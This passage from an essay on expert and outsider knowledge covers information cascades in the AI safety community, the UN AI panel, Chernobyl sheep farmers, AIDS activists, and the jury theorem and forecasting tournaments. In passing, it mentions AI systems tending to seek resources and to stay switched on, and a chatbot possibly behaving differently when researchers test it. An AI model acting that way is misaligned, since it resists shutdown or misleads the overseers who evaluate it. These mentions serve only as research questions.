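Once the first two speakers agree, a third whose own hint disagrees has two hints on one side and one on the other. The majority is right 70% of the time in that position, so the best choice is to follow it. The third speaker would have said the same thing with either hint, so the fourth learns nothing from the third's answer and is in the same position, as is every later speaker. Economists call this an information cascade.

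If the first two speakers disagree, the process repeats with the next two, and so on until a pair agrees. The chance that the first pair to agree is wrong is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. If 25 people instead wrote down their hints before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

When the first two speakers in a group of 100 are both wrong, about 69 of the other 98 will have a hint that points to the right answer, but none of them will say so. Nobody has excluded them, and each has made the best choice for someone who wants to be right.

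A sufficiently well-informed outsider can break a cascade. Someone whose hint is right 95% of the time should contradict the first two speakers, with about 78% confidence. But this works only if the rest of the group knows how good the outsider's evidence is, and Collins's tests with the physicists suggested that people are often poor at recognising expertise outside their own field. Real discussions also differ from the model because people give reasons, and a good reason can persuade the group even late in the discussion.

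In another way the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that speakers know exactly who is copying whom. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) points out that members of a group often can't tell how many people reached a view independently. If a listener hears ten people give the same answer and treats it as ten separate hints, the odds in favour of that answer seem to be (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. But if eight of the ten were only following the first two, the true odds are about 5 to 1. Evidence from an outsider that is strong enough to overturn odds of 5 to 1 could then fail to persuade the listener.

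Cotton-Barratt also distinguishes deferring to somebody because they know better from deferring because they are in charge. A new employee may adopt the boss's assumption about when human-level AI will arrive so that the team can plan, and a year later believe it. If members of a group must hold a view to belong, the employee has even less reason to check it. When a view passes through a long chain of people deferring to one another, the person at the start may change their mind well before those at the end hear about it.

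In *Dangers of deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022), AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen warns that groups in which many people defer will count the same evidence several times and leave promising ideas unexplored. *The problem of graceful deference*, a later essay, gives a personal example. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory (the study of how an ideal agent should choose), he would give a technical justification. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on it. He thinks many people's unspoken deference to Yudkowsky led the AI safety field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He doesn't think people can stop deferring, but he wants them to admit when they do.

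Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes seemed obvious at the time, and that he had written posts arguing against them. No gatekeeper had kept his objections from appearing in public, but they didn't carry enough weight. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes the reverse case, a very pessimistic post by Yudkowsky that had few substantial arguments but, in the writer's view, far more influence than a similar post by anyone else would have had.

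These are members' impressions of their own community, and they are hard to check. Four of the 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* also said that members don't think for themselves enough. Cotton-Barratt thought the effective altruism community was doing pretty well compared with most others, though it was some way short of ideal.

### Evidence that the field is open

Some members describe almost the opposite experience. Anyone can post on the community's public forums, and these members say a good idea from an unknown writer is very likely to reach somebody influential. Members also joke that disagreeing with Yudkowsky is LessWrong's favourite activity. One member who came from public health was pleasantly surprised by how readers responded to posts from a stranger, and doubted that academia would have been as welcoming.

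Credentials seem to matter less in AI safety than in most technical fields. According to Transformer, many of the most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with shaping their decision to join the field. People with no job in the field can also earn a place on the Alignment Forum by writing well, while a job in alignment isn't enough on its own.

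But people whose posts did well are more likely to stay and praise the forum than people whose posts did poorly. A better test would be to publish equally good essays under well-known and unknown names and compare the responses.

Even members who praise the forums' openness say that a good idea usually has to be based on certain premises. One is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Another is that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. People who challenge these premises may get a lukewarm response or have to make an unusually strong case.

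Members have a sensible reason for this, since most newcomers who reject the premises raise objections that members have answered many times, and a group can't make progress if it keeps reopening its foundations. Epidemiologists don't keep debating whether germs exist, but they have a century of evidence for germs, while these premises concern systems that nobody has built yet. If one of the premises is wrong, the field most needs to hear from the newcomer who notices.

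The AI safety field has recently paid more attention to the general public, which, according to Transformer, it traditionally excluded "by design". Transformer reports that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares met the US senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. The next month, Soares spoke at a protest outside AI companies in San Francisco. A new eight-week fellowship teaches online video creators to explain the risks of AI. Leicht and McCoy disagree about whether this kind of campaigning will help. It clearly lets more people hear the field's arguments, but a video audience has no more influence over the research agenda than before.

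### The UN panel and the EU's rules

Governments choose advisers more formally. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to a new scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence for governments but doesn't make rules. They came from an open call that drew more than 2,600 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. This is more open than asking around among friends, though more than 98% of the applicants were not chosen.

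Digital Watch describes the members as coming "from across regions and disciplines". The United Nations itself emphasises balance in gender, region and level of technological development. This brings in people whom a panel drawn from California and London would miss, but it doesn't guarantee a mixture of fields, since every region has computer scientists. The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, do come from different fields.

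The panel's preliminary report, published in July, covered seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A panel covering those topics needs economists, lawyers and child psychologists at least as much as it needs people who can train a model. However, a broad list of topics doesn't ensure that the right specialists write about each one.

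An open call doesn't remove the influence of networks and money. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments also have their own interests. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, and that the assembly heard an objection to the breadth of the panel's mandate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments want assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

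Critics of the European Union call its rule-making technocratic, meaning that officials and specialists settle matters that belong to politicians or the public. This is only partly fair to the EU's AI Act, because elected politicians argued over and voted on which uses of AI to ban, including some kinds of facial recognition. Wang cites those bans as an example of a society deciding what it will accept.

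The charge that outsiders are shut out fits the next stage better, when European standards bodies settle much of the act's technical detail. Their committees meet for months or years. A large company can pay an engineer to attend, but a small charity usually can't. Yet some of the details involve value judgments, such as how much a hiring system's error rates may differ between men and women. A charity that campaigned successfully for a rule against discrimination may have no one present when the committee sets that limit.

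### Credentials, premises, connections and money

An informed outsider might lack the right degree, reject the field's assumptions, know nobody in it, or be unable to spare the time. The evidence is much stronger for some of these obstacles than for others.

Credentials seem to be the weakest barrier within the AI safety community. They have mattered much more when academics ignored people who wrote on forums. So the common picture of AI safety as a field of qualified experts who look down on amateurs is mostly wrong, at least historically.

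There is better evidence that the field filters people by whether they accept its premises. An economist who accepts that AI could be catastrophic and wants to discuss insurance will probably get a hearing, but one who thinks the worry is confused probably won't, even if their economics is good. Members of the field describe this filter themselves, and the split between safety and ethics follows a disagreement about which harms matter most. This filter is the easiest to defend, provided that somebody in the field still reads the serious objections.

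The claim that connections affect who gets into the field has the most support. Observers, members and journalists all describe people getting in through others they know, and the co-authorship figures are at least consistent with this. This doesn't show that AI safety is worse than other small fields, many of which also recruit through friends, but recruiting this way matters more in a field that advises governments on risks to everyone.

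Connections also matter more when places are scarce. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A programme this selective has to reject many capable people, and busy reviewers are likely to favour names they recognise.

*The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous essay by a product designer, describes how being shut out can feel. An organisation working on AI safety and animal welfare rejected the designer three times in nine months. It then described the designer's product in its fundraising material and asked for unpaid help with graphics. The designer also applied for a design job at another AI safety organisation, got an automated rejection and found that 2 of its 31 technical employees were women. This is one person's account, and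 the organisations haven't had a chance to respond. If it is accurate, the first organisation must have seen some value in the designer's work.

The essay also shows why money is hard to separate from connections. The designer had a full-time job and could volunteer in the evenings. Someone with two jobs or small children couldn't, and wouldn't appear in a study of rejected applicants because they wouldn't apply. Universities face the same problem on a larger scale. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department could afford.

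Funding no longer depends so heavily on a few donors. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. A researcher turned down by one donor now has more places to apply. But most of this money pays for full-time AI safety work, so it does little for a labour lawyer who wants to spend two weeks commenting on a draft rule and then return to practising law. Paying for those two weeks would help the lawyer, whereas dropping degree requirements would make little difference.

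## What people with practical experience know that specialists miss

Paying a labour lawyer to comment on a draft rule makes sense only if the lawyer knows something the specialists need but don't know. Two well-known cases suggest outsiders sometimes do. After the Chernobyl accident, sheep farmers in the north of England understood their animals much better than the government's advisers did. In the 1980s and 1990s, American AIDS activists, many of them patients, helped redesign drug trials. Both accounts are largely accurate, although the farmers' story has been slightly embellished in retelling.

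### Three weeks that became 26 years

In early May 1986, after the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl had travelled about 4,000 kilometres, thunderstorms washed caesium out of it onto the British uplands. The government said there was no risk to health. On 13 May its agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the limit of 1,000 (one becquerel is one radioactive decay a second). On 20 June the government banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and North Wales from moving or slaughtering sheep, and said the ban would last three weeks. Scotland soon had similar restrictions. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, roughly a fifth of all the sheep in the country, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

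The scientists based their estimate of three weeks on how quickly lambs excrete caesium. The amount in a lamb's body halves about every 12 days, so about 30% is left after 21 days, and even a lamb that started at 3,300 becquerels per kilogram would end up just under the limit. But the estimate holds only if the lamb stops eating caesium. The scientists thought it would, because their research was on lowland clay soils, where caesium binds to the clay and new grass is uncontaminated.

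Upland soil is mostly acid peat, which leaves caesium free for roots to take up. Suppose that each day grazing adds 80 becquerels per kilogram to a lamb (an invented figure) and the lamb gets rid of about 5.6% of what it carries. Its level will settle at about 1,400, where the two amounts balance, and waiting will not bring it below 1,000. Howard and Beresford (1989), in *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem*, found the same kind of pattern on a Cumbrian farm, where caesium levels in the sheep dropped when they came down to enclosed pasture and rose again when they went back to the open fell.

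On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists took about two years to work out what had gone wrong, and the last restrictions stayed in place until 2012.

### What the farmers knew

Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the valley pastures, where the grass was cleaner, but hill farms have very little valley grass. One farmer told Wynne's team that it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another explained that selling twenty lambs leaves more grass for the next twenty, so keeping them all would also damage the following year's lamb crop. A farmer who heard one official mention straw as feed thought no sheep would look at it.

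The bad advice cost farmers money. From August 1986 they could sell contaminated sheep if an inspector marked them with paint, and the buyer could move the animals but not slaughter them until they passed a new test. Prices for marked sheep collapsed. Scientists told farmers to wait because contamination would soon fall. Some waited, found that it hadn't fallen, and lost their compensation because they hadn't sold within the set period. Meanwhile, lowland farmers bought marked sheep cheaply, let them lose the caesium on clean grass and sold them at a large profit. Most of a hill farmer's yearly income depends on deciding when to sell lambs, so hill farmers were the specialists on this question, and Collins and Evans credit them with contributory expertise.

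The best-known example is a trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on fenced plots at different concentrations and compared the sheep there with sheep on untreated ground. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

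The published results fit this account less neatly. Beresford, Lamb and colleagues (1989) report in *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* that caesium fell in the sheep on both treated pastures. Ewes on the repeatedly treated pasture lost 18% of their weight and ate 39% less grass. Wynne says in a footnote that the researchers blamed the bentonite and overlooked the fences. But the untreated sheep were presumably fenced in too, and Beresford and colleagues single out the ewes on the repeatedly treated pasture. It seems at least as likely that the ewes disliked eating clay. The farmers were right that sheep would lose condition, but they may have been wrong about the cause.

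They had a better point about what such a trial could show, since sheep on a small plot can't choose where to graze as they do on an open fell. Even the biologist Lewis Wolpert accepted this in *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a hostile review of a book that included Wynne's research. He asked whether the affair was much more than an ordinary row with a local authority, and why Wynne hadn't interviewed any scientists. Wynne's notes do list scientists among the interviewees, although nearly all the quotations come from farmers.

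### Did the farmers predict how long it would last?

In the talk abstract *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, the law professor Ari Waldman tells the story as a contest between forecasts. The physicists said three weeks, but the farmers, who knew no nuclear physics, correctly "predicted years, if not a decade".

Wynne's 1992 article does not report that farmers predicted years of contamination, and parts of it suggest that they expected it to end sooner. Farmers kept their lambs back for a few more weeks, which they would hardly have done if they had expected the contamination to last for years. Nisbet quotes a Welsh farmer who remembered being told, and presuming, that it would all be over in "weeks or months". *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026), the published version of the talk, drops the prediction. It says instead that farmers warned that a three-week restriction ignored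 the unusual soil and how the sheep grazed, and it cites another of Wynne's works. In the 1992 article, the farmers' objections are about sheep, grass and markets, and scientists rather than farmers eventually found the mistake about soil chemistry.

Some other specialists may have known at the time. Ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had warned the government and that its advisers, who thought like physicists, had ignored them. People tend to remember having been right, and Wynne left the question for further research. But if the ecologists' account is accurate, the government could have avoided its worst scientific error by listening to specialists in a related field.

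By February 1988, a landowners' group in North Wales was claiming that restrictions might have to last 30 years, the closest anyone in the countryside came to a correct long-range forecast. In Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, a minister replied that there was "no evidence" for 30 years, and that the group's claim about how caesium leaves the soil relied on an American study of silt loam, which didn't apply to upland peat. That criticism was fair, but it applied equally to the government's own use of clay soils in 1986. The landowners were much closer on the duration, though they may have been partly lucky, and a long forecast was easier to make after a ban meant to last three weeks had lasted 20 months.

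### Where the caesium came from

Many farmers suspected that the caesium hadn't come from Chernobyl. The Sellafield nuclear complex stands on the coast below the fells, and in 1957 a reactor fire there spread caesium over much the same hills. The area that stayed under restriction formed a crescent close to the plant. Farmers also remembered the secrecy after the fire, though specialists who believed in the deficit model might have put their suspicion down to ignorance. The farmers asked the ministry for caesium measurements taken on the fell tops before Chernobyl. The ministry sent figures from after Chernobyl, then older figures from the coastal strip, but nobody had measured the fells before the accident.

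Scientists could tell old caesium from new by comparing two isotopes (forms of the same element). In fresh Chernobyl fallout, caesium-137 was about twice as radioactive as caesium-134, according to Chaplow et al., in *Post-Chernobyl UK radiocaesium surveys*. Caesium-134 loses half its radioactivity in about two years and caesium-137 in about thirty. By 1986 almost none of the caesium-134 from the 1957 fire was left, so the old deposits were nearly pure caesium-137. The share from Chernobyl is therefore roughly:

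Chernobyl share of caesium-137 = (ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137, corrected for decay since 1986) / 0.53

A corrected ratio of 0.53 means that all the caesium came from Chernobyl, and a ratio of 0.265 means that half did.

At first officials presented the isotopes as proof that Sellafield had nothing to do with the contamination. Later measurements were less clear-cut. Beresford, Howard and colleagues (1992), in *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium*, found that pre-Chernobyl caesium made up 59% and 44% of the caesium-137 at two restricted sites in west Cumbria. Horrill and Howard (1991), in *Chernobyl fallout in three areas of upland pasture in West Cumbria*, put the older share at 17%, 38% and 34% on three pastures.

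The farmers were right that a good deal of caesium was there before 1986, but wrong if they thought little had come from Chernobyl. The older caesium also included fallout from nuclear weapons tests, which this ratio can't distinguish from fallout from the 1957 fire. More of the older caesium had sunk below the roots, so it contributed less to what the sheep ate than its share of the caesium in the soil suggests. The farmers' distrust led them to ask a good question, but answering it required laboratory measurements.

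The sheep farmers in Wynne's study rarely asked in public whether Sellafield had contaminated their land. Many had relatives or neighbours who worked there, and they had an economic interest in not finding a permanent source of contamination next door. Wynne's team heard most of these doubts in private interviews, so an official who judged local opinion from public meetings would have missed them.

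### Measuring the sheep together

Relations improved as farmers and scientists spent time measuring sheep together. Farmers gathered the animals, helped the monitoring teams and talked through the results with them. They also saw how rough the measurements were, since the monitor had to hold a counter against the animal's backside and "sheep do jump about a bit". One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed, but only three failed again when the monitor retested them. This rightly worried the farmer, because retesting only the failures can correct mistaken fails but not mistaken passes, so the number of failures can only go down.

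Checks after slaughter were more reassuring. In 1989 inspectors tested more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas and found none above the limit. Farmers came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who lived in the area and admitted what they didn't know, but they never stopped distrusting central government.

In 1997 government-funded scientists discussed alternatives to the restrictions with farmers, conservation bodies and others. One was to give sheep capsules of Prussian blue, a pigment that reduces how much caesium the gut absorbs. The restrictions continued after the farmers or other groups rejected many of the options, partly because treating the animals might harm upland lamb's image as a natural product.

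The restrictions on sheep ended after specialists began to judge the risk by how much radiation a person who ate the lamb would receive, rather than by whether each sheep was below 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. The Food Standards Agency found sheep above the old limit on only 4 of 78 restricted farms. It estimated that the people who ate the most lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1. The agency held a workshop with farmers and then a public consultation, which drew 15 responses. A few Welsh farmers worried that shoppers would misunderstand the risk and avoid Welsh lamb. The agency lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012 and received no complaints from consumers.

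Nisbet credits the shared measurements with restoring farmers' dignity and keeping consumers' confidence. That seems plausible, but Nisbet works for the international radiation protection body whose guidance prompted the new approach, and co-wrote the report on the 1997 talks. There was also no comparison area where officials measured the sheep without the farmers' help, so nobody knows whether the cooperation shortened the restrictions.

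### AIDS patients and drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States went further than the farmers and won voting seats on the committees that oversaw drug research. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they learned enough science to be useful there. Many started with the plan for a trial that patients could join and worked backwards to the biology. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for members of the protest group ACT UP. Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers on one drug, about a foot high, and read it about ten times before it made sense.

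Their early efforts weren't always good. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later considered Harrington a "very sophisticated important contributor".

The activists knew how patients behaved in trials. To get clean data, researchers excluded people who had taken certain other drugs, and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took extra medicines. Terry Sutton was at risk of going blind from an infection, but because he had already tried one drug, he couldn't join a trial of another that might have helped. Some patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other drugs once they were in.

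Patients who secretly take the drug being tested can spoil a well-designed trial. Suppose a drug would cut deaths from 20% to 10%, but three in ten patients on the placebo (a dummy pill) get the drug elsewhere. Deaths in the placebo group then fall to 17%. The apparent benefit shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, and researchers need nearly twice as many patients to detect it. Looser rules can produce better data, as well as being kinder, if they persuade more patients to follow the plan.

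This argument already existed when the activists took it up. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to get a clean answer, with "pragmatic" trials, which are run under the messy conditions of ordinary medicine. The activists preferred pragmatic trials, as some statisticians and doctors already did, and helped to win broader entry criteria, a wider mix of patients and permission for participants to take other medicines during trials.

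AIDS activists also wanted access to experimental drugs outside trials. Senior US health officials backed a "parallel track" policy in 1989 and formally adopted it in 1992. It allowed people who couldn't join a trial to get some of these drugs while the trial was still running. Researchers worried that patients who could get a drug this way wouldn't enrol in trials.

The dispute over placebos was harder to settle. When researchers stopped the first large trial of the drug AZT in 1986, 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with 1 on AZT. Activists objected to trials that could get an answer only if untreated patients died, and once AZT was available, researchers often compared new drugs with AZT instead. They kept using placebos where nobody knew whether treatment helped. In 1993, researchers published results from the European Concorde trial of people who had HIV but no symptoms.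 Over about three years, those who took AZT immediately survived no longer than those who started on a placebo and switched to AZT when they became ill. If the trial had had no placebo group, many people without symptoms might have kept taking a toxic drug early with no gain in survival.

Some leading activists moved back towards fastidious trials, partly because the benefits of the existing drugs had become so uncertain. Others accused them of losing touch with the people they spoke for. Epstein describes a divide between "lay expert" activists, who could debate with virologists, and "lay lay" activists, who couldn't. Many of the lay experts were well-educated white men, and other activists resented their better access to officials. These tensions contributed to formal splits in several cities. One activist said of those years that she had represented activists, not people with AIDS.

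The activists had other assets besides knowledge. More than 1,000 people joined each of two demonstrations at government health agencies, and researchers needed patients to enrol in their trials. Epstein shows that the activists changed how researchers ran trials, but doesn't measure whether effective drugs arrived sooner as a result.

Some of what activists wanted was also a matter of values. Martin Delaney, a San Francisco activist, had joined a trial of a hepatitis drug that cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997). The researchers halted the trial because of the side effects, but Delaney thought the cure was worth the nerve damage. He was entitled to make that judgment for himself, although his experience gave him no special insight into how often the drug caused such damage.

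### South Africa and the AIDS dissidents

The South African government listened to outsiders who were wrong about AIDS. In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki told parliament that the antiretroviral drug AZT might be dangerous, citing literature on the internet. In 2000 he appointed an advisory panel that brought mainstream scientists together with AIDS dissidents, who denied that HIV causes AIDS. His government then delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs in public hospitals, although a trial had shown by 1994 that AZT cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV from about 25% to 8%.

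*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) compares the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could feasibly have treated. It estimates that the delay in providing treatment caused more than 330,000 deaths and led to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. The figures depend on how fast a treatment programme could have grown, but even a much slower programme would have saved a very large number of people.

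This case only partly supports the argument against listening to non-specialists, though people sometimes use it that way. The best-known dissident on the panel, Peter Duesberg, was a distinguished molecular biologist and an expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The main non-specialist was President Mbeki. Weinel (2007), in *Primary Source Knowledge and Technical Decision-Making*, argues that Mbeki had read scientific papers but couldn't tell from them that the controversy was over among specialists. Collins had the same difficulty with Joe Weber's paper on gravitational waves, until he asked the physicists.

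But South African patients mostly supported the drugs. The Treatment Action Campaign, a group that included many people with HIV, fought for access to them. In 2002 it won a Constitutional Court ruling that required the government to make nevirapine, another drug that protects babies from HIV, more widely available.

Living with a disease doesn't protect people from false beliefs about its cause. In the 1990s, ACT UP's San Francisco chapter came to deny that HIV causes AIDS. People who felt worse on the HIV drug AZT had real knowledge of its side effects, but they couldn't tell from their own illness whether they would have died sooner without it.

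### Why famous cases mislead

A book by Collins and Trevor Pinch covers the sheep farmers in one chapter, *The science of the lambs*, and the AIDS activists in the next. Collins and Evans built their case for uncertified expertise around the same farmers, and Waldman has now brought them into law. These are good cases to study, but writers chose them after the outcome was known. A farmer who gave scientists bad advice in 1986 would probably not appear in any of these works.

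Selective reporting can make experienced outsiders seem right far more often than they are. Suppose they raise 1,000 objections to specialists' plans, and 50 are right. Scholars describe 40% of the right ones, because they make good stories, and 2% of the wrong ones. The literature then contains 20 objections that were right and 19 that were wrong. A reader would conclude that such outsiders are right about half the time, when the true figure is one in twenty.

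Selection can also make outsiders look less reliable than they are. South Africa is famous because so many people died, whereas a president who read some fringe science and then took the health ministry's advice would get little attention. Correct objections can also go unnoticed if people voice them only in private, as the farmers did with their doubts about Sellafield. The famous cases therefore show that specialists sometimes lack knowledge that outsiders have, but not how often.

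To estimate how often people with practical experience are right about something specialists missed, a researcher would have to choose which decisions to study before knowing how they turned out. The researcher could take every objection that farmers, nurses or engineers submitted to a set of public consultations, separate the factual claims from the value judgements, and check the factual claims some years later. This would miss people who never replied, but it would include the objections that turned out to be wrong.

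### What the successes have in common

In both successes, specialists had applied knowledge from controlled conditions to less controlled ones. They had treated clay soil and fenced plots as a guide to the open fell, and obedient patients on no other treatment as a guide to frightened people who would take anything that might help. The farmers and activists dealt with the real conditions every day. Their claims were also fairly easy to check, since too many lambs strip a valley pasture within days and a trial with unattractive rules soon runs short of volunteers.

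Practical experience was a better guide to what would happen than to why. The farmers knew that the sheep in the bentonite trial would lose condition, but may have been wrong about the reason. They noticed that the contamination was worst near Sellafield, but couldn't tell how much of it was old. Buyers of the AD-X2 battery additive couldn't tell from using it whether it worked. Finding a cause usually requires comparing cases that differ in only one respect, which specialists are generally better placed to do.

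Waldman uses the case of the sheep farmers to argue that AI policy should draw on more kinds of expertise than computer science, including lay expertise. The case supports this more for some questions than for others. A software volunteer who says that most users take months to install a fix is describing something she has watched for years, and download records could quickly confirm it. Somebody who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year may know a lot about the mistakes it makes, but that experience can't show whether the chatbot behaves differently when researchers test it. Answering that question requires a controlled comparison, as does measuring the effect of the battery additive.

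## How well outsiders judge and forecast compared with specialists

A farmer can see within days that too many lambs are stripping a pasture, but much of AI policy depends on things nobody can see yet, such as what models will be able to do in two years. Practical experience may be a poor guide to these. Two mathematical results suggest that a group can judge such questions well even if most of its members can't. Researchers have also collected forecasts about AI from specialists and non-specialists since 2022 and can now check some of them, which provides more direct evidence.

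### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each member has the same chance of being right, and they judge independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If each member's chance is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

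Take three people who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of people n, the calculation adds up the probability of every possible correct majority:

P(majority right) = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

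C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The table gives the chance that the majority is right in three cases:

| Group size | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 70% |

Seventeen people who are each right 60% of the time do as well by majority vote as one specialist who is right 80% of the time, and a panel of 101 does much better. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, which can easily happen when the obvious answer is wrong, a large group will almost certainly get the answer wrong.

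In the last column, 70% of the questions are straightforward, and each person gets those right 75% of the time. On the other 30%, everyone has read the same misleading article, and each person is right only 25% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority vote in a large crowd gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so a crowd of any size can't do better than 70% and now does worse than the specialist who is right 80% of the time.

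Real groups share errors in many ways besides information cascades. Members of a citizens' assembly hear the same witnesses, which probably makes each member more accurate but also lets a bad witness mislead them all at once. Specialists who trained in the same place and read the same forum have the same weakness. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, so it can't help with value questions.

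### Hong and Page on diverse groups

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page made the bolder claim that "diversity trumps ability" in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They based this claim on a computer simulation and a theorem.

In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 points are arranged in a circle, each with a random value, and problem-solvers search for the highest. Each solver has an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, which makes 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers. A solver with the list 4, 12, 13 checks the point 4 places ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same with 12 and 13, and repeats the list. It stops when none of its three steps would reach a higher value. Hong and Page compared the ten solvers that did best on their own with ten chosen at random.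 The random ten did better as a group because the best solvers tended to be similar and got stuck in the same places.

The theorem is more general, and it assumes that:

- no solver ever makes an answer worse, and a second attempt by the same solver changes nothing;
- no solver can reach the best answer from every starting point;
- whenever the group is short of the best answer, at least one of the available solvers can improve on it;
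- one solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page claimed that, under these conditions, a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers will beat an equally large group of the best individual solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that these assumptions already contain the conclusion. Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best answer. Another 10,000 throws will pick the best solver more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that one solver, who sometimes gets stuck. The random group therefore wins because it includes every solver. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and real people wouldn't all get stuck in the same place if they could divide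 up the work. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated, but that it holds if every point must have a different value.

Thompson reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation but disputes the explanation. They measured diversity by comparing two solvers' lists position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, those groups did worse than the median random group. Thompson attributes the random group's success to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

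The philosopher Daniel Singer defended Hong and Page's explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. Thompson's own examples support this. The position-by-position measure counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Thompson's ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes between them, while the ten random ones use 19. The random group therefore seems more diverse, which would explain why it gets stuck less often.

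A harder objection to answer is that "ability" in Hong and Page's simulation is quite unlike expertise. The values are random, so a solver that does well on one circle has learned nothing that would help on the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues found that when problems were less random, the best individuals could form the better group. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the theorem's assumptions to allow what it presents as a fair comparison, and derives the opposite result, that ability trumps diversity. It also criticises Landemore, who had used the theorem to argue that large groups of citizens can decide well.

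The simulation gives a reason to add someone with unusual methods to a team if everyone can recognise an improvement. Software repair often meets this condition because the team can test each fix, but a group forecasting AI can't check today which of two forecasts for 2030 is better.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on forecasting threats to humanity. The institute reports that 89 of the 169 participants were specialists and 80 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Few were specialists in the subjects of the 2022 tournament, so comparing the two groups is a good test of whether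 general skill at judging can make up for a lack of technical knowledge.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own kind, then joined mixed teams of specialists and superforecasters, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts. They could win money for explanations that their teammates found useful, and they wrote more than 5 million words. By the end, these were the median estimates for the years up to 2100, with AI specialists answering the questions about AI:

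| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
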